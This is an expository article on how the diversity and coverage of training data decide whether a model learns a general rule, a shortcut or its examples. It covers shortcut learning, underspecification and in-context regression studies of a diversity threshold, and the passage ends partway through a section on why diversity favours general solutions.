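# How the diversity and coverage of training data determine whether a model learns a general rule

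## What separates learning a rule from learning a shortcut or the examples?

In machine learning, people fit a computer program, called a model, to examples instead of writing out its instructions. The model contains many adjustable values, called weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, so that its performance improves (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The model's generalisation is how well it then performs on inputs that were not in the training data.

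A model can reach a perfect score on its training data in several ways. It may have memorised the answers. It may use a shortcut, a simple procedure that gives the right answer on the training data but fails elsewhere. Or it may have learned the rule, the general procedure that gives the intended answer on every case, including new ones. The training score alone doesn't distinguish between these, and the difference can matter a good deal. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital system, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with each hospital's pneumonia rate to make reasonably good predictions using very little information about lungs.

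The variety of the training data strongly influences whether a model learns the rule, a shortcut or the examples. In some experiments, the outcome changes abruptly from memorisation to a general solution once the number of distinct training tasks passes a point called the diversity threshold. But "variety" covers several properties of a dataset, and they do not all help prevent the same failure.

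### The stages of training

Most of the evidence concerns language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Developers then adapt it, mainly by two methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the training on prompts paired with the desired responses; Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as imitation of expert behaviour. In reinforcement learning (RL), a reward function scores the model's own attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more probable.

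Instruction tuning is a variant of supervised fine-tuning in which the prompts are instructions, such as "summarise this letter", and the examples show how to carry them out. It is meant to help with more than the tasks in the dataset, and according to *A Survey of Large Language Models in Discipline-specific Research* (2025), instruction-tuned models also do better on tasks that the tuning data did not include.

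In-context learning involves no training. A user writes a few solved examples into the prompt, say three English words with their French translations, and the model continues the pattern with a fourth. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, contrasts this with instruction tuning, which changes the model's weights. The ability to learn in context comes from earlier training, though, so here too the model may be inferring a new task from the prompt, or it may be retrieving one it has stored.

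### A worked example with two digits

In one very small task, the input is an ordered pair of different digits and the correct output is the larger digit. Of the 90 possible inputs, 45 are ascending, such as (3, 7), and 45 are descending, such as (8, 5). If the training set contains all the ascending pairs and no others, at least three procedures fit it without error.

| Procedure | Answer on (3, 7), in training | Answer on (8, 5), not in training |
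|---|---|---|
| Look the pair up in a table of the 45 training cases | 7 | no entry |
| Output the second digit | 7 | 5 |
| Output the larger digit | 7 | 8 |

Someone who wants to improve this training set can change four things about it.

Volume is the number of examples, including repetitions. A developer who copies each pair a thousand times has 45,000 examples, but the entries in the table above don't change. Diversity is the number and variety of distinct cases, which is already as high here as ascending pairs allow. Coverage is the part of the space of possible cases that the training set includes, which in this example is only the ascending half. The pair (8, 5) is a disambiguating example because the rule and the shortcut give different answers on it. They give the same answer on all 45 ascending pairs.

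The diversity of a training set therefore doesn't determine whether it rules out a particular shortcut. If the rule is "output the larger digit", a training set of only two pairs, (3, 7) and (8, 5), rules out "output the second digit", which the 45 ascending pairs could not do. It is still a poor training set, because two answers are easy to store and other shortcuts fit them, such as "output whichever digit is greater than 6". A good training set needs cases that contradict the likely shortcuts, and enough different cases that storing them or finding another shortcut is not easier than learning the rule.

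Even an example that distinguishes the rule from the shortcut does not force a model to learn the rule. A model trained on the 45 ascending pairs plus (8, 5) can fit all 46 by outputting the second digit except on (8, 5), where it outputs 8. This patched shortcut is still wrong on the other 44 descending pairs.

Even among procedures that always return one of the two input digits, 2<sup>45</sup> different assignments of answers, about 35 trillion, agree with the training set, because training fixes the answer on the ascending pairs but leaves two options on each of the 45 descending pairs. Adding (8, 5) to the training set removes half of these assignments. After 44 descending pairs have been added, two assignments remain, and only the last pair reduces them to one. By then the training set covers every input, and a lookup table does as well as the rule. Nobody can list all the inputs of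 a realistic task, so something other than the data must help determine which procedure the model learns.

### Why the training loss leaves the choice open

Training works by reducing a loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones. For SFT, Jiang and colleagues give the standard form:

L(θ) = average over all (x, y) in D of −log p<sub>θ</sub>(y | x)

Here D is the training set, x is a prompt, y is the desired response, θ is the weights, and p<sub>θ</sub>(y | x) is the probability that the model with those weights assigns to y. The formula includes only prompts in D, so two settings of the weights that give the same probabilities on D have the same loss, whatever they do on other inputs. In the digit task, the lookup table, the shortcut and the rule can all assign probability 1 to the right answer for every ascending pair. Each then has a loss of zero,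 the lowest possible, so the loss cannot distinguish them.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, examined a closely related problem they call underspecification. A training pipeline is underspecified when it can return many predictors that perform equally well on held-out data, which are examples from the training domain that the developer sets aside for testing. This definition is stricter than a tie in training loss because the predictors must also tie on the usual test. One of their illustrations comes from epidemiology. Early case counts determine how fast an epidemic is growing, but many combinations of transmission rate and infectious period produce the same early growth and different later courses. In their experiments with neural networks, changing only the random seed, the number that sets such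 things as the starting weights, could alter a model's performance on stress tests while barely changing its ordinary test score.

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small language models to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", a model can form the right question by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main one to the front, because they are the same word. The two rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the first auxiliary, "doesn't", belongs to the relative clause and the main one is "does". All the question-forming examples in training were ambiguous, meaning that both rules gave the right answer. Every model scored 100% on new ambiguous sentences. On sentences where the rules differ, the runs whose behaviour had settled ended at about 100% or about 0%. With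 some mixtures of training data, both results occurred among models that differed only in their random seed.

When several procedures fit the training data, the model's prior determines which one it learns. The prior consists of the tendencies that the model brings to a stage of training from its architecture and earlier training. Geirhos and colleagues use the related term inductive bias for the assumptions that make some solutions easier to learn than others. They trace these assumptions to the architecture, the training data, the loss function and the optimisation method.

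One demonstration used pictures of stars and moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could classify the images by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. People would normally go by shape. A simple fully connected network, in which each unit receives input from the entire image, learned location. A convolutional network, which applies the same detectors across the image, would not have taken this particular shortcut, even when trained on the same pictures and labels.

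A pretrained language model's prior includes whatever it learned in pretraining. A model that has already processed a lot of text about larger and smaller numbers may well learn the rule "the larger digit" from the 45 ascending pairs, whereas a small untrained network might learn to go by position. The same fine-tuning set can therefore be adequate for one model but not for another. Developers mostly cannot tell in advance what a model's prior is. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) describes matching an architecture or training method to a dataset as still largely trial and error.

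### Which tests can tell them apart

Developers usually test a model by splitting the data at random, training on one part and testing on the other. This is an in-distribution test, because the test cases come from the same source as the training data. Suppose a developer trains on 36 of the ascending pairs and tests on the remaining nine. The lookup table fails because it has no entries for those nine, but "output the second digit" and "output the larger digit" both score 100%. An in-distribution test can therefore expose memorisation, but it can't detect a shortcut that holds throughout the source of the data.

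To expose the shortcut, the developer needs an out-of-distribution test, whose cases differ from the training data in a stated way. The test must include cases where the suspected shortcut and the rule give different answers. On the descending pairs, the shortcut scores 0% and the rule scores 100%. Ascending pairs of larger numbers, such as (12, 47), also lie outside the training distribution, but "output the second number" is correct on all of them. Whoever designs the test must therefore first have some idea of what the shortcut might be.

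The network did very well on new images of stars and moons that kept the old placement, but its accuracy fell to random guessing when Geirhos and colleagues changed the placement. They used the term "shortcut learning" for a pattern that researchers had been reporting under many names, including dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect. They also explain why more data does little to prevent it. If the cows in a collection of photographs nearly always stand on grass, a classifier can detect grass instead of cows, and it can still do so with ten times as many photographs from the same source.

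Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, ran an experiment similar to the two-digit example but larger. Each prompt held a three-token sequence with the pattern ABA or ABB, followed by the first two tokens of a new sequence, which the model had to complete in the same pattern. In the most biased training sets, half of the vocabulary appeared only in the A role and half only in the B role, so a model could succeed by associating each token with its role, without comparing tokens to one another. In-distribution accuracy stayed close to its maximum. When Li and Webb reversed the roles at test time, models trained with a 100-token vocabulary and two patterns failed, although models trained with the same vocabulary size but without the bias had generalised well to ordinary test cases.

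With a larger vocabulary, models passed the reversed test at every level of bias, even when no token ever changed roles in training. This complicates the lesson of the digits, because at that level more diversity led to the rule without any training example that contradicted the token–role shortcut. The rule and the shortcut both still fitted the data, so the added tokens must have changed which one training reached more readily. Li and Webb saw the same dependence on vocabulary size and bias in multilayer perceptrons, a much simpler architecture than the transformers behind current language models. The prior therefore doesn't depend only on the architecture, and a disambiguating example is sometimes unnecessary. Without one, whether a model learns the rule depends on how the data and the prior combine, and a developer has to test for it.

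### What studies mean by "diversity"

Such results are hard to compare because researchers measure diversity in different ways. Li and Webb alone vary four things under that name: the number of distinct training examples, the size of the vocabulary, the number of patterns, and the share of tokens tied to one role. The last is largely disambiguation in the sense used above. Qin and colleagues count distinct syntax trees, so two sentences with different words but the same structure count as one.

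The wider literature is no more consistent in how it measures diversity. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2025) examined about 300 papers with "diverse" or "diversity" in the title. Only about 60% of them quantified diversity, using roughly 80 measures under more than 100 names. The survey borrows a three-part division of diversity from research on ecology and economics. Variety is the number of categories in a collection, balance is how evenly the items are spread over them, and disparity is how much the categories differ.

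Many recent measures start from embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts as points in a space where similar texts lie close together. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) collected 21 of these measures in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* and found that they can give the same data substantially different scores. Even the name Remote-Clique refers to the sum of the distances between points in one paper and their mean in another. The choice of measure also matters in practice. *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning* (2025) found that vocabulary-based measures correlated only weakly with the performance of models trained on instruction sets of 10,000 examples each.

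A better general-purpose measure would still miss whether the training data contradict a shortcut. If (8, 5) replaces (5, 8) in the set of 45 ascending pairs, the set still has 45 distinct pairs that occur equally often, so variety and balance are unchanged if every pair counts as a category. But the new set contradicts "output the second digit", which was consistent with every pair in the old set. To detect that difference, a researcher has to compare the rule's answer with the shortcut's answer on each pair, and a score computed from the inputs alone doesn't use those answers.

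## How many different tasks must a model see before it infers new ones?

Researchers can avoid the difficulty of measuring diversity by inventing a family of tasks and choosing how many to include in the training data. Kirsch and colleagues did this in 2022 with a toy classification problem, where in-context learning emerged as the pretraining tasks became more diverse. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied the same question in linear regression. There, the best possible memorising predictor and the best possible general predictor both have exact formulas, so they could compare a trained model with each.

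### The regression experiment

A task in this experiment is a list of eight numbers, the vector w. An input x is also a list of eight numbers. To get the output, one multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and adds some random noise ε:

y = w·x + ε, where ε has variance σ² = 0.25

A prompt contains up to 16 pairs (x, y), all produced by the same w, which is not given in the prompt. For each pair, the transformer has to predict y from x and the pairs before it. It can do this well only if it works out w from the earlier pairs.

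Before training, Raventós and colleagues fixed a set of M task vectors drawn at random from a normal distribution. Every training prompt used one of these vectors, with fresh inputs and fresh noise. Because no prompt repeated, storing answers could not help the model, but it could store the M vectors. The researchers could vary the diversity of the training data (M) independently of its volume (the number of prompts). Their main model had eight layers and trained for 500,000 steps on 256 prompts at a time, or 128 million prompts in all. They tested it on the M training tasks and on new vectors from the same normal distribution.

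Suppose a predictor knows the M training vectors and can assume that w is one of them. The best it can do is the discrete minimum mean squared error estimator, or dMMSE, which takes a weighted average of the stored vectors:

ŵ<sub>dMMSE</sub> = Σ<sub>i</sub> p<sub>i</sub> w<sub>i</sub>, with p<sub>i</sub> proportional to exp(−(1/2σ²) Σ<sub>j</sub> (y<sub>j</sub> − w<sub>i</sub>·x<sub>j</sub>)²)

The weights p<sub>i</sub> add up to 1. The sum over j measures how badly the stored vector w<sub>i</sub> fits the examples in the prompt, and a vector that fits badly gets a weight close to zero. After enough examples, a single stored vector usually has nearly all the weight.

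If w can instead be any vector from the normal distribution, the best predictor is ridge regression:

ŵ<sub>ridge</sub> = (X<sup>T</sup>X + σ²I)<sup>−1</sup> X<sup>T</sup>y

Here the rows of X are the inputs in the prompt, y is the list of their outputs, and I is the identity matrix. The formula is ordinary least squares with an extra term, σ²I, that pulls the estimate towards zero when there are few examples. It contains no training vector, so in this setting ridge regression is the general rule and dMMSE is memorisation.

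A one-dimensional example shows how much dMMSE and ridge regression can differ. Suppose the only training tasks are w = +1 and w = −1, and the true task is w = 0.5. The prompt contains two examples at x = 1 that happen to have no noise, so both outputs are 0.5. The squared errors add up to 0.5 for the stored task +1 and 4.5 for −1. With σ² = 0.25, the tasks' weights are in the ratio e<sup>−1</sup> to e<sup>−9</sup>, or about 3,000 to 1, so dMMSE estimates w as 1.00. Ridge regression gives 1/(2 + 0.25), or 0.44.

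| True task | Examples at x = 1 | dMMSE estimate | Ridge estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (new) | 2 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 (new) | 20 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| 1 (in training) | 2 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

Further examples bring ridge regression closer to the new task, while dMMSE puts more and more weight on a wrong one. But dMMSE is more accurate on tasks from training, so memorisation has the lower training loss. This makes it a harder case for the rule than the two-digit example, where the lookup table, the shortcut and the rule all had zero loss. A transformer that fully minimised its training loss on the regression prompts would match dMMSE for any finite M.

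### A threshold between 2<sup>14</sup> and 2<sup>15</sup> tasks

With up to about 2<sup>6</sup> (64) training tasks, the transformer behaved like dMMSE. Its error on the training tasks was about as low as it could be, but it did much worse than ridge regression on new tasks. With more training tasks, it became less like dMMSE and more like ridge regression. It became far better than dMMSE at new tasks, while its training loss stayed above the minimum.

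This change looks gradual when plotted against M, but Raventós and colleagues located a threshold by holding M fixed and varying the amount of data. They raised the number of prompts per step from 256 to 512 and then 1,024. From 2<sup>10</sup> to 2<sup>14</sup> (16,384) tasks, the extra data moved the model's predictions away from ridge regression. At 2<sup>15</sup> (32,768) tasks and beyond, it moved them closer to ridge regression, on both training tasks and new tasks. The second result is unexpected because the loss rewards dMMSE, so more prompts per task should push a model towards dMMSE at any M. When they doubled the number of training steps instead, the crossover came at the same number of tasks.

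Adding more examples of each task therefore makes the model worse at new tasks when the number of tasks is below the diversity threshold, such as 1,000, and better when it is above, such as 50,000.

Raventós and colleagues take the reversal as a sign of a phase transition, in which a model given unlimited prompts per task would jump from dMMSE to ridge regression at a definite number of tasks. This extrapolates from a fourfold increase in data, and the models above the threshold might simply not have trained for long enough to memorise. To check this, they trained a smaller four-layer model, whose threshold lies between 2<sup>11</sup> and 2<sup>12</sup> tasks, for up to two million steps of 512 prompts. With few tasks, the model first approached ridge regression and then drifted towards dMMSE. The number of steps it took to come closest to ridge regression grew in proportion to M<sup>0.47</sup>,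 where M is the number of tasks, so four times as many tasks roughly doubled the time. Above 2<sup>10</sup> tasks, the model kept approaching ridge regression until the end of the run, well past the step at which this formula predicted it would turn towards dMMSE.

They also tested whether the transformer might be memorising imprecisely, with a blurred region in place of each stored vector. They built a version of dMMSE with this blur and tuned the amount to suit new tasks, but the transformer still beat it. On tasks halfway between two training tasks, a model trained on 2<sup>5</sup> tasks did no better than dMMSE, while one trained on 2<sup>15</sup> did as well as ridge regression.

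Ridge regression is optimal only if the tasks come from a normal distribution. When Raventós and colleagues drew them from a Laplace distribution, which produces more extreme values, the models above the threshold learned the optimal predictor for that distribution. A finite sample of tasks was apparently enough for the models to learn what kind of distribution the tasks came from.

### What moves the threshold

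The number of tasks a model needs grows slowly with the dimension of the problem. The threshold was roughly 2<sup>14</sup> tasks in 8 dimensions, 2<sup>15</sup> in 16 and 2<sup>16</sup> in 32, or about 2,000 tasks per dimension. The prompts also grew, to twice as many examples as dimensions, and the noise rose with the signal. The space of possible tasks grows exponentially with the dimension, so a predictor that relies on having a stored task near every new one soon has too few. With 2<sup>20</sup> training tasks, about a million, dMMSE fell further behind ridge regression as the dimension rose. The transformer stayed close to ridge regression in all three cases.

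Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, lowered the threshold. The effect was consistent as the experimenters raised the penalty over three orders of magnitude, although the models also became less accurate. Adding capacity through extra layers or wider embeddings raised the threshold in the small model, but wider embeddings made no difference in the main model.

The threshold therefore depends on both the dataset and the model. A set of 2<sup>13</sup> tasks is above the threshold for the four-layer model but below the threshold for the eight-layer model. With that dataset, more examples per task would bring the smaller model closer to the general rule but move the larger one further from it.

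### One task per dimension in linear attention

Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, derived a transition of this kind mathematically, for a much simpler model. Attention is the operation by which a transformer combines information from different positions in the prompt. Linear attention keeps the products between positions but leaves out the normalisation and the other layers. On a regression prompt with ℓ examples in d dimensions, the model then comes down to

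ŷ = x<sub>new</sub>·Γs, with s = (d/ℓ) Σ<sub>i</sub> y<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>

plus a small term that depends on the squared outputs. Lu and colleagues scale the inputs so that s is a noisy estimate of w, and the estimate improves as the prompt gets longer. Training only has to find the matrix Γ, which has about d² entries. For very long prompts, a good Γ simply leaves s as it is.

The prompt needs a number of examples proportional to d, because w has d unknown entries. The training set needs a number of prompts proportional to d², because Γ has that many entries. The number of distinct tasks must be proportional to d, because the model must learn how tasks vary in every direction. If there are fewer tasks than dimensions, the training tasks have no component in some directions, and the model cannot learn from the training data how to handle a new task that points in one of them.

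Lu and colleagues measure generalisation by the gap g between the error on new tasks and the error on training tasks. For ridge regression the gap is zero. For linear attention they let the dimension go to infinity, and the number and length of the prompts grow beyond the scales just given. The gap then depends on the number of tasks per dimension, κ = M/d:

g = (1 − κ)(1 + cρ/(1 + ρ)) if κ < 1, and g = 0 if κ > 1

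where ρ is the noise variance and c is a constant that reflects the balance between the number of prompts and their length. Without noise, half a task per dimension leaves a gap of 0.5, and the gap closes at one task per dimension. When prompts and training data are more limited, it fades in proportion to 1/κ instead of vanishing. The gap of dMMSE falls far more slowly, and Lu and colleagues argue that closing it takes a number of tasks exponential in d.

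In 8 dimensions, the linear-attention result, taken literally, would put the transition at 8 tasks, whereas Raventós and colleagues found a threshold above 16,000. Both numbers grow in proportion to the dimension, but they differ by a factor of about 2,000.

Much of the difference comes from what each model can memorise. Two later papers, *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) and *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026), point out that linear attention cannot exactly represent the memorising predictor, dMMSE. Its single matrix cannot store a long list of vectors or weight them exponentially. Once the training tasks cover every direction, further training cannot find a better memorising solution. A transformer can get close to dMMSE, and doing so keeps lowering its loss, so it needs many more tasks before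 extra data stops moving it towards dMMSE.

The two figures also mark different events. The performance gap between new and familiar tasks closes at one task per dimension, while extra data changes from harmful to helpful at 2<sup>14</sup> to 2<sup>15</sup> tasks, which is a stricter criterion. Raventós and colleagues' transformer had already begun to beat dMMSE on new tasks at a little above 64 tasks, or eight per dimension, much nearer to the theory. Lu and colleagues also trained small transformers with the usual nonlinear attention in 20, 40 and 80 dimensions, and the gap came close to zero at slightly less than one task per dimension. They used only 10d² training prompts in d dimensions, or 64,000 in 80 dimensions, compared with 128 million in the earlier experiment. A transformer can evidently show a low transition after modest training and a high threshold after much more.

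### The solvable models of 2026

Four papers from the autumn of 2026 extend this theory. Two mostly support it in new settings. The other two, one by Cagnetta and Christensen and one by Turnbull and Simon, change what a diversity threshold means.

In *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets*, Gu, Xu and Zdeborová (2026) replaced the linear tasks with ones whose output is a nonlinear function of a·x, where the vector a defines the task. They used fewer tasks (24) than dimensions (32), and raised the number of training prompts from 288 to 1.2 million. They compared two models. The feature learner applies attention to the raw inputs and then a learned nonlinear function. The kernel learner first passes each input through a fixed nonlinear map, and has about 300 times as many attention weights to train. Outputs have a variance of 1, so a model that always answers zero has an error of 1.

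| Model, after 1.2 million prompts | Error on the 24 training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Feature learner | 0.046 | 0.354 |
| Kernel learner | 0.037 | 0.657 |

The theory of Gu and colleagues predicts that even with unlimited prompts, errors on new tasks would level off at about 0.36 and 0.67. With many tasks as well as many prompts, the errors on new and familiar tasks become equal. The kernel learner, with its extra weights, fits the 24 training tasks better but new tasks worse, which is consistent with the finding that capacity raised the threshold in small transformers.

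Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, solved exactly how linear attention of finite size changes during training. In 10 dimensions with 10 training tasks, the error on new tasks rose during training, while the training error fell almost to zero. With 100 tasks, both fell. But every prompt in their training set has its own task, so 100 tasks also means 100 prompts, and the result cannot separate the effect of diversity from that of volume. In a simplified version of their model without weight decay, good generalisation begins only after the number of prompts passes d². Lu and colleagues also need on the order of d² prompts, but only about d distinct tasks. Bai and Huang say that the change in their model is not strictly a phase transition, because they do not let the size of the system go to infinity.

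Cagnetta and Christensen studied a task slightly closer to text than regression. Each document in their setup has one topic, which is a list of probabilities for the K words in a vocabulary. The document consists of T words drawn at random with those probabilities. The model trains on documents from M topics and must predict the next word. The counterpart of dMMSE is a predictor that is given all M topics and infers which one the document has. The counterpart of ridge regression is a rule that works for any topic. It adds one to the number of times a word has appeared so far, then divides by the length of the text so far plus K. After ten words from a vocabulary of 32, a word that has appeared four times gets a probability of 5/42, or about 12%.

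The counting rule has few parameters, and the amount of data needed to learn it does not depend on the number of topics, M. The topics have about MK parameters between them, where K is the vocabulary size, and a model can learn them only once the training set contains more than roughly MK words. With 512 topics and a vocabulary of 32, this is about 16,000 words, or 128 documents of 128 words. If M is much larger than K/2G, where G is the average amount by which the counting rule lowers the loss compared with uniform guessing, the model learns the counting rule first and keeps using it until the training set reaches this size. Doubling the number of topics doubles this threshold. Small transformers followed both predictions. With a 64-word vocabulary and 32 topics, they did worse on new topics than uniform guessing would, but with 8,192 topics they applied the counting rule to familiar and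 new topics alike.

In this model, diversity postpones memorisation but does not prevent it. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that a large enough corpus will always end the general phase unless something like regularisation or a limited training budget keeps the model there. They prefer to call this specialisation, because the model stores topics rather than documents. Raventós and colleagues believed that above their threshold the model would keep approaching the general rule. The two accounts are hard to distinguish by experiment, because a model that still follows the general rule when training ends may have abandoned it with more training, and the longest run in the regression experiment covered about a billion prompts. The break in the M<sup>0.47</sup> pattern is evidence against a simple delay, but it does not rule out a very long one. It seems safest to treat the range from 2<sup>14</sup>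 to 2<sup>15</sup> as the threshold only for the amounts of training that Raventós and colleagues tried.

Turnbull and Simon went back to the original regression tasks and found the same order of events in kernel regression, which predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between prompts and learns no internal features. As the data grow, kernel regression first predicts with the average of the training tasks, then comes close to ridge regression, and finally turns into dMMSE. Their more surprising result came from a simple network trained in three dimensions on only four tasks, chosen to average to zero and vary equally in every direction, as the corners of a regular tetrahedron do. The network began to learn the general solution after about a million prompts. Once it had done so, it handled new tasks almost perfectly, and after a billion prompts it had still not begun to memorise the four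 training tasks.

That network memorises slowly in any case, so their test with 12-layer transformers is stronger evidence. They used the same dimension, prompt length and noise as Raventós and colleagues, with 256 training tasks, far below the threshold. They adjusted every set of tasks to have an average of zero and equal spread in all directions, so the sets differed mainly in kurtosis, a statistic that describes the shape of a distribution beyond its average and spread. All the transformers at first approached ridge regression, the general solution. The one trained on ordinary random tasks then memorised them. A transformer whose tasks had 30% of the usual kurtosis stayed near ridge regression for longer, and one whose tasks had the kurtosis removed stayed near it throughout training.

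Turnbull and Simon conclude that the number of tasks matters less than how closely the set resembles the normal distribution behind it. When an experimenter draws tasks at random, a larger set resembles the distribution more closely, so the number of tasks is a fair measure of resemblance. When the experimenter picks the tasks, the number can be badly misleading. The same was true of the two digits, where one well-chosen pair did what 45 ascending pairs could not. But whoever picks the tasks must already know the distribution, which nobody does outside a laboratory.

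### What the threshold means for language models

The figure of 2<sup>14</sup> tasks does not carry over to language. It depends on the dimension of the problem, the size of the model, the weight decay, the length of training and the choice of tasks, and most of these have no agreed equivalent for language. Raventós and colleagues say it is unclear how to divide a large body of text into tasks and count them. It is also unclear how much the tasks people set in prompts differ from those in the pretraining data. So nobody can say whether a given language model is above or below such a threshold, or whether it has a single threshold.

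The regression tasks are also unusually alike. One formula solves all of them, and the new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks. A collection of text can contain a huge number of tasks and still lack a whole type, such as proofs or legal drafting in some language, and counting its tasks would not reveal the gap. Whether a rule extends to regions that training left out is a separate question that needs different tests. Lu and colleagues also assume that a model goes over a fixed dataset until it fits the data, whereas language models mostly see fresh text at every step. The researchers expect that some of their results would not hold under that change.

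The regression results still give reason to doubt that more data is always better in other settings. Below the threshold, a larger dataset with the same tasks made the transformer worse at new ones, and Raventós and colleagues argue that developers need to increase diversity and volume together. They also conclude that if a moderate number of tasks is enough, language models may be able to solve many problems in context that look quite unlike their training text. But for regression, they could tell whether a model had memorised by comparing its answers with those of dMMSE and ridge regression. Language has no such pair of formulas, and a correct answer to an unfamiliar prompt does not by itself show whether the model inferred the task or retrieved a similar one.

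## Why does greater diversity favour the general solution?

With enough training tasks, the regression transformer stayed close to the general rule even though memorising the tasks would have lowered its training loss. The model may have lacked the capacity to store all the tasks, it may have learned the rule before it could memorise them, or its prior may favour the rule because the rule is simpler. These explanations lead to different predictions about the effects of larger models, altered learning speeds and longer training, and experiments have tested several of these predictions.

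### Limited capacity

A model has a fixed number of weights, and every memorised task uses some of them. The general rule needs the same number however many tasks there are. If capacity is what limits memorisation, the model memorises for as long as the tasks fit and learns the rule when they no longer do.

A rough count casts doubt on the simplest explanation, that the model runs out of room to memorise the tasks. The main transformer that Raventós and colleagues trained had 128-dimensional embeddings and eight layers, with about 1.6 million weights in those layers. At the upper end of their threshold, 2<sup>15</sup> tasks of eight numbers each, it would have to store only about 262,000 numbers. But the model also needs weights to compare each stored task with the prompt, and nobody knows how compactly a transformer can do that.

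The effect of model size is ambiguous too. Adding capacity to a small transformer raised the threshold, and Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, similarly found that transformers with wider layers kept memorising at higher numbers of tasks. Larger networks may have room to memorise more, but they may also memorise faster, which would raise the threshold even if smaller networks had enough room. An experimenter can separate these explanations only by finding out whether a model that learned the rule could have memorised instead.

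### Learning speed

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, checked this on a small classification task. Before training, they drew M items, each a list of 63 random numbers, and gave each item a random label, +1 or −1. A prompt contained 100 labelled items, then repeated one of them without its label. The model could recall the missing label from its weights or copy it from the item's earlier appearance in the prompt. Copying is the general solution because it also works on items not seen in training.

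The model had one attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a stack of fully connected layers. With far fewer than about 10,000 item–label pairs, it memorised the labels and did not learn to copy, and with far more it did the reverse. Near 10,000, runs that differed only in their random seed either memorised or learned to copy, with few in between.

Nguyen and Reddy explain this with a simplified model in which the attention layer copies, the MLP memorises, and the output is the sum of the two. The two parts are independent except that they learn from the same errors. As the MLP memorises more labels, fewer errors remain, so the attention layer learns more slowly.

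Let c(t) be the average probability that the MLP assigns to the wrong label at time t in training. It starts at ½ and falls as the MLP memorises. The effective learning time for the attention layer is then

I<sub>M</sub>(t) = 2 ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>t</sup> c(s) ds

Without any memorisation, c stays at ½ and the effective time equals the actual time. Learning to copy takes an effective time t<sub>copy</sub>, which is proportional to the number of examples in the prompt. The model therefore learns to copy only if

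t<sub>copy</sub> < I<sub>M</sub>(∞)

The capacity explanation covers the case where the MLP is too small to memorise every pair. Some error then always remains, so I<sub>M</sub> grows without limit and the model eventually learns to copy. If the MLP can memorise every pair, I<sub>M</sub>(∞) is finite, and the outcome depends on which part of the model learns faster.

To find out which case applied, Nguyen and Reddy trained MLPs separately on 500 to 50,000 pairs. I<sub>M</sub>(∞) was finite throughout, so the MLP still had room at five times the threshold. It also followed a scaling law:

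I<sub>M</sub>(∞) ∝ M<sup>0.7</sup>

Ten times as many pairs take about five times as long to memorise, while t<sub>copy</sub> stays the same. In this task, diversity favours the general solution by slowing memorisation.

The scaling law also predicts how the diversity threshold grows with prompt length. If t<sub>copy</sub> is proportional to the number of examples ℓ in the prompt, the threshold should be proportional to ℓ<sup>1/0.7</sup>, or ℓ<sup>1.43</sup>. In the original model, Nguyen and Reddy measured an exponent of 1.41, so doubling the prompt length multiplies the threshold by about 2.7. The agreement between the two exponents is good evidence for the explanation, because the 0.7 came from MLPs trained without any prompts.

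The threshold depends on the balance of labels in each prompt as well as the number of pairs. Random prompts usually contain slightly more of one label than the other, and the unlabelled item is a little more likely to have the more common label. This weak clue helps the attention layer start learning to copy. When Nguyen and Reddy put exactly 50 items of each label in every prompt, many more runs failed to learn to copy, and the threshold rose sharply.

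The theory does not explain why the exponent is 0.7, and the measurement assumes that all items are equally common. In data with a long tail of rare items, the MLP may never memorise the whole tail, in which case the model ends up copying, however slowly it learns to do so. Nguyen and Reddy accept that capacity may matter in other settings.

### Fit against complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues tried to predict the network's behaviour without examining its internals. They trained transformers on linear regression, on a version of Nguyen and Reddy's classification task, and on draws of coloured balls from urns, where the model has to estimate how common each colour is. For each task they defined a memorising predictor and a general one (dMMSE and ridge regression for the linear regression task), and treated the transformer's output as a weighted average of the two.

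The weights depend on how well each predictor fits the training data and how complex it is:

η = γn<sup>1−α</sup>(L<sub>gen</sub> − L<sub>mem</sub>) − ln 2 · (C<sub>mem</sub><sup>β</sup> − C<sub>gen</sub><sup>β</sup>)

weight of the memorising predictor = 1/(1 + e<sup>−η</sup>)

Here n is the amount of training, L is a predictor's average loss on the training tasks, and C is its complexity in bits. When η is zero, the two predictors have equal weight. The complexity term acts as a prior against long solutions, and the loss term is the evidence for memorising, which accumulates during training. Ideally, C would be the length of the shortest program that implements the predictor, but that is not computable in general, so Wurgaft and colleagues compressed each predictor's code and data with several programs and used the smallest compressed size.

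Adding training tasks lengthens the memorising predictor but not the general one. It also reduces the advantage of memorising, because a large sample of tasks resembles the distribution it came from.

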